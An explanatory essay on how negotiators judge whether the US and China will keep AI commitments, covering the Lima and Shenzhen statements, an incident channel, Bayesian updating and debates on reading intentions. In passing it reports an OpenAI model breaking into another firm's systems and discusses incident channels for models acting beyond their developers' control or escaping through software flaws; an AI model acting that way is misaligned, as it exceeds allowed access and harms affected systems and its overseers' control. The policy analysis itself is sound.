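# Judging a Counterpart's Intentions and Commitments in AI Governance Negotiations

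## What a negotiator has to judge

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Donald Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision made with artificial intelligence (AI). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent added that the two countries' competition over the technology would not affect the agreement. A negotiator has to judge what evidence would be enough to believe that both governments will keep it.

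In most negotiations about AI, governments and AI companies promise each other restraint, testing or access, and whoever receives a promise has to estimate what the other party will do once the talks are over. The counterpart is that other party, whether a state or a company. A commitment is any stated promise to do something or refrain from it, legally binding or not. Scholars of international relations and arms control have studied this problem for decades, mostly in negotiations over missiles, tariffs and pollution.

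A state can lose by trusting a counterpart too much or too little. One-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, so states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. But a government that wrongly expects cheating passes up an agreement that would have held. In September 2026 Bessent dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, as quoted in a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He stated a prediction about Chinese conduct as fact and based American policy on it.

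### Five questions

"Will they keep their word?" is really five questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. What did the counterpart promise? The content of a commitment is the set of acts it requires or forbids, together with who must comply and for how long.
2. Does the counterpart mean it? It does if its present plan is to do what it promised.
3. Will it still want to keep the promise later? That depends on what keeping and breaking the promise will be worth to it at each later date, under conditions that may have changed.
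4. Can it deliver? It can if it has the means, and enough control over its own agencies, the firms on its territory and whoever holds office next.
5. Would anyone see a breach? The answer is the probability that the other side would detect a violation, and recognise it as one, in time to respond.

A good answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, Bessent described the November agreement as a rule about military operations. An account of the same meeting by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no military pledge. Xi could be entirely sincere about that and still not have promised what Bessent described.

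A state can sign a clearly worded treaty without intending to keep it. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep or break treaties, most states have ratified the main human rights conventions, and some did so with no serious intention of abiding by them.

A government may also sincerely promise in January to hold back, then change its mind in June because a rival has pulled ahead. But governments sometimes still want to keep a promise after the obvious reason for keeping it has gone. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on US oil prices as part of a bargain with Germany and Japan. Putnam (1988), a political scientist's analysis of how domestic politics shapes diplomacy, notes that the Germans and Japanese had irrevocably done their part more than six months before Carter acted. The temptation to renege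 should have been overwhelming. Yet almost nobody in the administration treated the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage.

Even a sincere negotiator sometimes cannot carry out a promise. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, a party could keep its word but chooses not to. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and a negotiator who deliberately breaks a promise has an incentive to blame the legislature. Each of the Bonn negotiators seems to have trusted another to keep a promise only when it was "clear and within his power".

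Finally, a party may keep a promise without the other side being able to tell. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited tests of such a system's "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against classified internal rules. It satisfied itself that the tested items could not work as components, usually because of power limits or other design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The November agreement has a similar weakness. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer is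 making a decision or only approving whatever the software recommends.

### Who judges, and whom

Leaders, diplomats and intelligence agencies judge a counterpart by different evidence. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders rely heavily on "vivid" information such as one-on-one meetings and often ignore their own experts, whereas intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. The research concerns how these people judged, not how well. It does suggest that a president and an intelligence agency can disagree about the same promise because the president relies on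 a personal impression of sincerity and the agency on military capability.

Company executives also make these judgements, sometimes about firms they have never negotiated with. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. How much restraint a company is willing to show depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Outside evaluators have a narrower job, which is usually to check whether a company did what it said it would do. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models from January 2028.

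Companies differ from states as counterparts because a company is subject to a government. The Center for American Progress describes state attorneys general investigating OpenAI after its models broke into another firm's systems, and the federal government using export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. No one has that kind of power over the United States or China. But this power also makes a company's promises less reliable, since its government may forbid what it promised to do or order what it promised to avoid.

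States have the opposite difficulty, because many of their promises about AI depend on what companies do. Chayes and Chayes contrast two kinds of treaty. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater restrained only governments, and any government can refrain from setting off a bomb. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions also binds states, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, so each state has to pass and enforce laws and regulations. A pledge about military command resembles the test ban, while a limit on training AI models looks more like the sulphur treaty, because companies do most of the training. Even capable governments can fail to control companies. International inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with export controls and, presumably,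 the will to enforce them.

### Intention, capability and incentive

Suppose State B promises not to train any AI model above a set compute threshold for one year. Compute is processing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty can state the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed. In this example, B's threshold is the total number of operations in a single training run.

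B's capability is what it could do, which depends on whether it has the chips, electricity and engineers for a run above the threshold. Its incentive is what it would gain from such a run minus what it would lose, including by getting caught. Its intention is what it plans to do. B might own an enormous data centre and stand to gain a great deal by cheating but have no plan to cheat, or it might firmly plan to cheat but have too few chips. Outsiders can estimate the chips and reason about the gains, but the plan exists only in a few people's heads and files. *Understanding the Challenge of China’s Rise*, a review of English and Chinese writing on the subject, criticises scholars for blurring the term "intention" and calls for a definition that separates it from motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy.

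It is easy to confuse a state's incentives with its intentions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the risk of defection is substantial because some parties may see a strategic benefit in violating an agreement. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't show what any particular state plans to do. The same country can also have competing incentives. The Center for American Progress reasons that Beijing has a selfish reason to want controls, because a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos would threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both have also professed AI's value for global competition. A negotiator who knows that a counterpart has reasons on both sides still has to judge what it intends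 to do.

### Updating on evidence

Suppose a negotiator initially thinks there is a 0.6 probability, called the prior, that B means its promise. B then admits inspectors to its data centres. The negotiator thinks a sincere B would do this with probability 0.9, and an insincere B with probability 0.3.

Imagine 100 states in B's position. Sixty are sincere, and 54 of those admit inspectors. Forty are insincere, and 12 of those admit them anyway. Of the 66 states that open their doors, 54 are sincere, which is about 0.82. That revised estimate is the posterior. The same sum is quicker with odds:

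posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.3) = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are again a probability of about 0.82. The likelihood ratio, here 3, is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Had B refused the inspectors, the negotiator would be comparing 6 sincere states with 28 insincere ones, and the estimate would fall to about 0.18. If admitting inspectors raises the negotiator's estimate that B is sincere, refusing them has to lower it.

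Now suppose that B's foreign minister declares that B takes the promise very seriously. A sincere government and an insincere one would each say this with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and the probability stays at 0.6. The statement may be true, but it gives no reason to revise the estimate. The same holds for any amount of evidence that is equally likely either way.

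Sheehan (2026) makes a practical version of this point in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", Americans cannot simply take their word for it. But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has put real thought into the risk and effort into guardrails. Detailed answers are hard to improvise, so they are evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 1, that the other side understands the risk and has prepared for it. Sheehan says explicitly that the confidence these answers build does not extend to the other side's intentions.

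The weak point in the inspection example is the 0.3 probability that an insincere B would admit inspectors. If B could do its forbidden training at a site they will never visit, it would lose little by letting them in. Raising that probability to 0.8 lowers the posterior from 0.82 to about 0.63. Whether a cheat would lose too much by imitating an act therefore matters more than how cooperative the act looks.

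The prior matters as well, and ideally it comes from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases. Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody can measure a general rate at which states keep their agreements. They ask how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Without an agreed rate, reasonable people start from different priors. After B admits inspectors, a sceptic with a prior of 0.3 and an optimist with a prior of 0.9 could agree on every likelihood and still reach posteriors of 0.56 and 0.96.

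The 0.82 is only the probability that B is sincere. Suppose there is a 0.85 chance that a sincere B still wants to comply throughout the year, and a 0.9 chance that a willing B can control its own companies. The probability that B is sincere and keeps the promise is then 0.82 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.63. The overall probability that B keeps the promise would be somewhat higher, since an insincere B might also comply because it lacks chips or fears detection.

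### Why AI makes the judgement harder

The technology changes quickly. Sheehan writes that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, and that its capabilities are changing while they try to find out. If training methods improve enough during the year, State B could stay below its threshold and still build the sort of model the threshold was supposed to prevent. Policies can also change quickly. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration went from a clear bias against regulation to a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models within a few months.

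AI models are also easy to copy. Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the US government accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. State B could keep to its training limit and still get a more powerful model by downloading or stealing it. Copies of a model are also harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because nobody can be sure of having found them all.

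Civilian and military uses of AI look alike from outside. A data centre that serves banks may contain the same chips as one that serves weapons designers. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree. States that want to curb a costly arms competition do not want to lose the technology's civilian benefits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that all compute above a treaty's threshold needs verification, which would cover a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

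Negotiators have few past agreements to learn from. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) called this a first step. Trump and Xi set up a channel for talks on AI in September 2026, and the Shenzhen agreement followed two months later. Three undertakings are far too few to establish a base rate. Anyone who wants a prior has to take one from nuclear, trade or environmental agreements, then decide how much an AI promise resembles those.

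## What was promised in the US–China statements on AI

To judge whether China or the United States has kept a promise about AI, we need to know what the promise requires. A complete commitment specifies who has to act, what they must do or avoid, how much is enough, by when, and what would count as failure. The two governments can make such commitments when they want to. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Trump's visit to Beijing in May, lists China's commitment to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year in 2027 and 2028, and a proportionate amount in 2026. This specifies the buyer, the goods, the amount and the dates, so anyone with customs statistics can work out whether China fell short.

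None of the promises about AI is nearly as complete, partly because AI incidents are harder to count than soybeans. But the two governments could name an office to answer emergency messages as easily as they could name a sum of money, and neither has publicly done so.

### Treaties, statements and recollections

A treaty obligation binds a state under international law, so a breach gives the other parties a legal claim. A political commitment is one that governments deliberately make non-binding. A government that breaks one can lose trust and goodwill, but the other parties have no legal claim. A joint statement is a single text that both sides have approved word for word, and it usually records political commitments. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other government has not approved. A minister's answers in a television interview also lack the other government's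 approval, and they are worded less carefully than a readout.

No treaty between the two countries covers AI, and they have published their understandings about it mostly in separate texts. Someone judging a counterpart therefore needs to know whether the counterpart's own government has put the promise in writing. China can disown something only Bessent has said far more easily than a sentence its own Foreign Ministry published.

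### Four meetings in two versions

| Leaders' meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | White House fact sheet omits AI; Bessent speaks of talks on "AI protocols" | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026"; a channel for SI incidents | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026"; a channel for AI incidents |
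| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions | Xi: AI must remain under human control; no mention of military decisions |

Fudan University traces official US–China talks on AI to the Biden–Xi summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

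The Lima promise came six months later and is the best documented of the four, because both governments reported publicly that Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Giving software the authority to launch would be a breach on any reading, though neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. The promise does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might depend on that software completely.

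After Lima, the official talks lapsed. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, the Beijing summit of May 2026 looked likely to end a two-year freeze. China's Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. However, the White House fact sheet covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI.

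The two sides also described the purpose of the talks differently. A Chinese spokesman spoke of two leading AI powers working together on governance. Bessent, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, said the United States would put in its own best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world". He doubted there would be talks if China were ahead.

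According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. The promise made in May to hold a dialogue was therefore kept within about four months, even though the White House had left it out of its fact sheet.

The two governments came closest to a common text in Washington that same week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which match almost clause for clause. The White House wrote that the countries "established" a dialogue, with its next exchange to occur "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue, with its next exchange to occur "in November 2026", so a session in mid-October would have satisfied only the American wording.

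A more telling difference is what each government calls the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House reported both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. But the official Chinese list of the summit's results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, as does the Chinese readout from Shenzhen two months later. The name itself doesn't affect anyone's safety, but either the White House overstated what China had accepted or China is not doing what it accepted, and an outsider cannot tell which. This is a reason for caution whenever only one government reports that "both sides agreed".

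Neither September text gives a date for the incident channel. Six weeks later, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the two countries as establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent was speaking to the television channel CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. In the passages that AsiaOne quotes, he gave three versions of the agreement:

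- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Suppose a general orders an offensive, and a drone taking part in it finds and destroys a truck without anyone approving the strike. If the promise requires humans to be involved in every military decision, the strike breaks it. If humans only have to be involved in launching a major operation, the strike doesn't break it, because a general ordered the offensive. If the promise forbids autonomy in major military actions, the answer depends on whether destroying one truck is a major action. "Involved" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, that an officer can veto it, or that somebody wrote the drone's rules of engagement a year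 ago.

The Chinese readout from Xinhua contains no military pledge. It uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" for a plan of action on the wider relationship, but presents human control of AI only as something Xi had called for. Xi had already said at the White House in September that AI should be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On the same day, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

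None of this contradicts Bessent. The White House left AI out of its May fact sheet, and the dialogue Beijing had announced took place anyway. Beijing may have had equally ordinary reasons for leaving a military understanding out of a short readout. But the only published evidence for the Shenzhen promise is one American official's account of a conversation, so a careful negotiator would ask Beijing to confirm the promise in a single wording before relying on it.

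### What the texts leave open

The incident channel has the most gaps. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to use it. If the channel had existed when OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems, Washington might not have had to tell Beijing, since no Chinese system was harmed. But the channel is supposed to be for events like a model acting beyond its developer's control, and Beijing might reasonably want to know how it happened.

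People on the Chinese side see the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October piece by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists what the two governments still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side does not report. The negotiators had little time in September and planned to take up specifics in November, so both sides knew the statements were vague.

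Public statements do not identify the channel's staff, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed two days before Shenzhen. Finding suitable people may be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can evaluate models, has authority over national security and understands industrial policy. A warning might therefore reach a diplomat who cannot judge it or an engineer who cannot commit the government to anything. Even the responsible ministry is hard to identify from outside. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman suggested asking "the responsible department".

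EconoTimes also found no public account of what happens after an alert. The recipient might have to acknowledge it, keep it secret, or help, or might have no obligation. A duty not to exploit the information in an alert deserves more attention than it has had. A warning that a model has escaped through a flaw in widely used banking software also alerts the recipient to the flaw, and nothing either government has published would stop the recipient from exploiting it.

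"Major" military action has no published definition. The two armed forces could define it by the weapon, the number of troops, the expected deaths or the rank of the officer who would normally decide. Each definition would leave a different set of decisions to software.

### The November round and the Miami summit

As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place or was postponed. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to use the round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed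 the next round as due that month.

The second round may have taken place with as little publicity as the first. The two governments held the first round inside their trade talks, and the Commerce Ministry mentioned it afterwards at a routine press conference. Neither text defines an "exchange", so officials might even count a conversation on the sidelines of the Shenzhen meeting.

The silence is some evidence that no round took place in November, and the method from the previous section gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of a November round at 0.7. The analyst thinks there is a 0.3 chance that officials would still not have announced a round by early December if it had taken place, and a 0.9 chance that they would say nothing if it hadn't. Out of 100 such cases, officials would be silent in 48, and the round would have taken place in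 21 of those. The estimate therefore drops to 21 out of 48, or about 0.44. These inputs are guesses, but similar ones would also take the analyst from fairly confident to unsure, until either government said whether the round took place.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. In September both governments recorded that the leaders intended to attend, and on 5 December RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump saying that Xi would come. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington was stripping the summit's agenda of substance and treating it as a setting for the two leaders. They are expected to discuss trade. AsiaOne mentions tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports and the future of the two countries' tariff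 truce, but no AI agreement. The meeting would still be a convenient time for the two governments to publish a shared sentence about military decisions, if they have one.

### Is vague wording a fault?

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately vague wording that both sides can accept because each can read it in its own way. Relations between Washington and Beijing rest partly on such wording. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said that it "acknowledges" the view, held by Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, that there is one China, without saying that it agreed. The two governments could now deal with each other, although they still disagreed about Taiwan.

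To agree on an exact definition of "major military action", each country would probably have to reveal which decisions its forces already leave to software. Neither is likely to tell a rival that, so the two countries may have had to choose in Shenzhen between a vague sentence and none. Loose arrangements can also become firmer over time. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the September summit that its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

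MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest dialogue in which experts exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks. They would not have the two sides negotiate anything like an arms control agreement or discuss export controls. If the two sides only compare methods, they have few definitions to disagree about.

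Ambiguity often only postpones a disagreement. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The English text does not specify all the territories, the French text is easier to read as meaning all of them, and governments have argued about the difference ever since. With military AI, the argument would probably begin in a crisis, after a machine had killed someone, with each government sincerely believing its own reading. By then, Washington might have become less vigilant because it believed China had promised more than it had.

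Critics of vague promises also complain that nobody can ever establish a breach. If "involved" can mean anything from approving each strike to having once written the software's rules, almost any conduct complies. A sincere government and an insincere one would then both appear to keep the promise, so apparent compliance would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguous language as one of the main reasons that states are accused of violations they do not think they committed.

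This complaint goes a little too far. Even a vague promise usually has a clear core, as the Lima promise does, and it gives the other side a continuing reason to ask awkward questions, such as how Chinese or American officers stay involved when a system reacts in seconds. Precise limits also have a weakness, because a state may stop just short of them. State B in the earlier example could train a model with one operation fewer than the threshold and still fully comply.

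The harm vagueness does depends on what the promise is for. It does little harm to a dialogue, since the parties mainly have to meet and talk. It does more to the military understanding, because the clearest part of that promise is the part outsiders can least observe. It does the most to the incident channel, which only works if both sides do the same thing quickly in an emergency. Officials who have never agreed on when to call will lose hours deciding whether to. The negotiators can also define an incident without either army disclosing how it fights, so they would give up less by being precise here than in the military case.

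### The incident channel, rewritten

The September texts promise "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" but give no further details. A version that an outsider could check might read as follows, with dates and hours included only as examples.

> From 1 March 2027, the United States and China will each staff a contact office day and night and publish its name. If an AI system operated from one country enters a computer system in the other against the AI operator's intentions, the office in the first country will notify the other office within 24 hours of hearing about it from the operator. The notice will state when the intrusion began, what kind of AI system carried it out and whether it has stopped. The receiving office will acknowledge the notice within two hours and will not use its contents to break into any system. Each office will send the other a test message on the first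 working day of every month. By 31 January each year, each government will publish a dated list of the notices, test messages and acknowledgements it sent and received. A late or missing notice, test message, acknowledgement or list is a breach.

An outsider could compare the two lists. If Washington lists a notice to Beijing on 3 May and Beijing does not list receiving it, at least one of them has made an error or a false statement. The lists can be checked even in a year without incidents, because each government should have sent the other twelve test messages. If a security company later reveals that an American model accidentally entered a Chinese hospital's network in June, anyone could check whether the lists include a notice about it.

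The draft still has gaps. It covers only one kind of incident, and the OpenAI model's break-in at another firm would fall outside it unless the model had crossed a border. An intrusion that nobody notices will not appear on either list. Because the time limit starts when the operator reports, a government that preferred not to know could discourage its companies from reporting. Outsiders also could not easily check compliance with the ban on exploiting a notice.

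The words "against its operator's intentions" are there because neither government would agree to give notice of its own spying. They leave a loophole, since a government caught with a break-in missing from its list of notices could avoid the charge of breach by saying the break-in was intentional, though that would be an uncomfortable admission.

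## Whether another party's intentions can be known

The draft rule on incident notices exempts deliberate break-ins. To apply the rule, Beijing would have to know what Washington intended, which outsiders cannot check directly. Scholars disagree about whether a state can ever be confident of a rival's intentions. Many leaders have been confident anyway, often because of impressions they formed when they met the other leader.

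Even accurate knowledge of a person's plans can mislead a negotiator. Suppose State B's president signs the one-year training limit in January, and a perfect lie detector test shows that the president intends to keep to it. The decision that matters may not come until October, and the test can't show what the president will intend then because that intention hasn't formed yet.

The test also examines only one person. In the book review *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) asks how a word for something in an individual's mind can apply to a state, and whether the minds of a few top leaders add up to the state's. One workable answer is to count as a state's intention only what its government has decided, as shown by its orders, budgets and approved plans. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told the US Secretary of State,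 George Shultz, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz trusted him, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced the withdrawal the following February. Shevardnadze was passing on a decision Moscow had already made. If he had only been expressing a personal hope, Shultz could have been right to think him sincere and still have misjudged the Soviet Union's intentions.

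### Rosato's argument and his critics

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that great powers cannot confidently judge each other's intentions, by which he means their plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He made this case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014). Four scholars with more hopeful theories, Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen, replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Their earlier work shows where each of them disagrees with Rosato.

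In a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato explains that only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force against a major rival. Even in a democracy, they face little pressure to reveal those plans, and they can lie if asked. Optimists answer that states sometimes get firsthand information anyway, a claim Rosato takes up in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book. A spy might steal a plan, but the government that receives it still has to decide whether to believe it. In the winter of 1938–39, British intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack on the West. Yarhi-Milo recounts that the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, thought the reports impossible to ignore, while the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, preferred the optimism of his ambassador in Berlin.

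Rosato also rejects the idea that outsiders can infer a state's plans from the kind of state it is. Historians with access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. Shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace, since in the First World War Germany fought four other great powers that Rosato counts as liberal. He maintains that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, because their leaders can use their authority and privileged information to get the policies they want.

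The claims of Haas and Owen need the most defense here. Owen's work on why democracies rarely fight each other argues that liberals trust states they believe to be liberal, and few people in London or Paris believed that of the Kaiser's Germany in 1914. Haas studied how American leaders judged Gorbachev. He concluded that greater tolerance and respect for human rights did not convince most of them, and that Gorbachev had to propose major democratic institutions first. This is evidence of what persuaded the Americans, but it doesn't show whether they were right. Still, a ruler who proposes competitive elections with secret ballots puts his own party's power at risk, and a ruler who only wanted a pause in the Cold War had less risky ways to seem friendly.

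Rosato also doubts that behaviour reveals much about intentions. Great powers seldom cut their arms by much, because doing so could leave them vulnerable. They cannot easily show peaceful aims by buying defensive weapons, since states have struggled to agree on which weapons are defensive, most famously at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. He also thinks that joining the League of Nations or the United Nations revealed little, because neither made members explicitly renounce force or allowed penalties for breaking the rules. The first reason seems wrong for the UN, whose charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force, but the five permanent members of the Security Council can indeed veto penalties against themselves. He thinks past actions help only if the leader, the goals, the domestic politics and the international situation are all the same as before.

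Glaser argues that an arms build-up can convince a rival that a state wants more than security, and a reduction should then reassure for the same reason. Kydd argues that a state with peaceful aims can prove them through acts that an aggressor would lose too much by copying. Rosato's main reply is that great powers rarely do such things. That is a good reason not to expect such evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence weak when it appears.

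Governments also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act friendly so that its victims relax, and Rosato adds that a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, found that even a purely verbal threat can carry information. When states negotiate over something important, a threat can damage their whole relationship, so a government that cares too little about the issue to run that risk has a reason not to bluff. Stated hostile aims can also be informative, because a peaceful government would gain little by advertising a wish for its neighbours' land, though it might exaggerate its willingness to fight back. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, paid close attention to Hitler's writings and to German speeches and broadcasts, and by mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the existing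 order in Eastern Europe soon.

Rosato thinks the worst problem is that intentions can change in the future. New leaders take office, sitting leaders change their minds, and a new technology or a shift in power can give either a reason to adopt different plans. No evidence about today's plans can rule this out. It matters less for short promises, because a government's plans could change completely during a thirty-year treaty but will rarely change much in the month between two test messages on an incident channel.

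Rosato concluded from this in 2015 that the United States and China were destined for intense competition if China kept rising. That conclusion also assumes that a state will treat a rival whose intentions are uncertain much like a hostile one. A negotiator who thinks a promise has a 0.8 chance of being kept isn't confident in Rosato's sense, but signing might still be sensible if a breach would do limited damage.

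Optimists also point out that several weak clues can add up, but this depends on how independent the clues are, and clues about a rival rarely are independent. Suppose a sincere state is 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to produce a certain clue. One such clue raises a negotiator's probability that the state is sincere from 0.5 to 0.6. Five independent clues of this strength multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the probability to 0.88. But if B's leaders have decided to deceive, they can arrange a friendly speech, a scientific exchange and a visit from a friendly delegation of engineers in the same week, and the three together provide little more evidence than one.

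In his book, Rosato tests his argument on five relationships that optimists regard as their best examples, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. According to Irfan, he finds lasting uncertainty in all five. Britain stopped competing with the Americans because it had too many rivals elsewhere, not because it trusted them. Irfan is less convinced by the Soviet case, since a state that could no longer afford to compete had arguably stopped being a great power. The British example is relevant to promises about AI because a state may keep one for years only because it lacks the chips to break it, which would reveal little about what it would do with more chips.

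### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), divided such evidence into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act, such as a toast, a treaty signature or the recall of an ambassador, that gets its meaning from a shared understanding. A dishonest government can often send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that the observer believes is inherently linked to a capability or intention, and is therefore hard for the counterpart to fake. State B's pledge to stay under its compute threshold is a signal, while the electricity its data centres draw is an index of how much computing they do.

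An index is only as reliable as the observer's theory of what it indicates. Someone who believes that rulers start wars to distract an angry public may see riots in a rival's cities as an index of coming aggression, while someone who rejects that theory would not draw that inference. An index can also stop working once the counterpart learns that others rely on it. If B knows that analysts watch the electricity supply of its largest data centre, it can split a forbidden training run among several smaller data centres.

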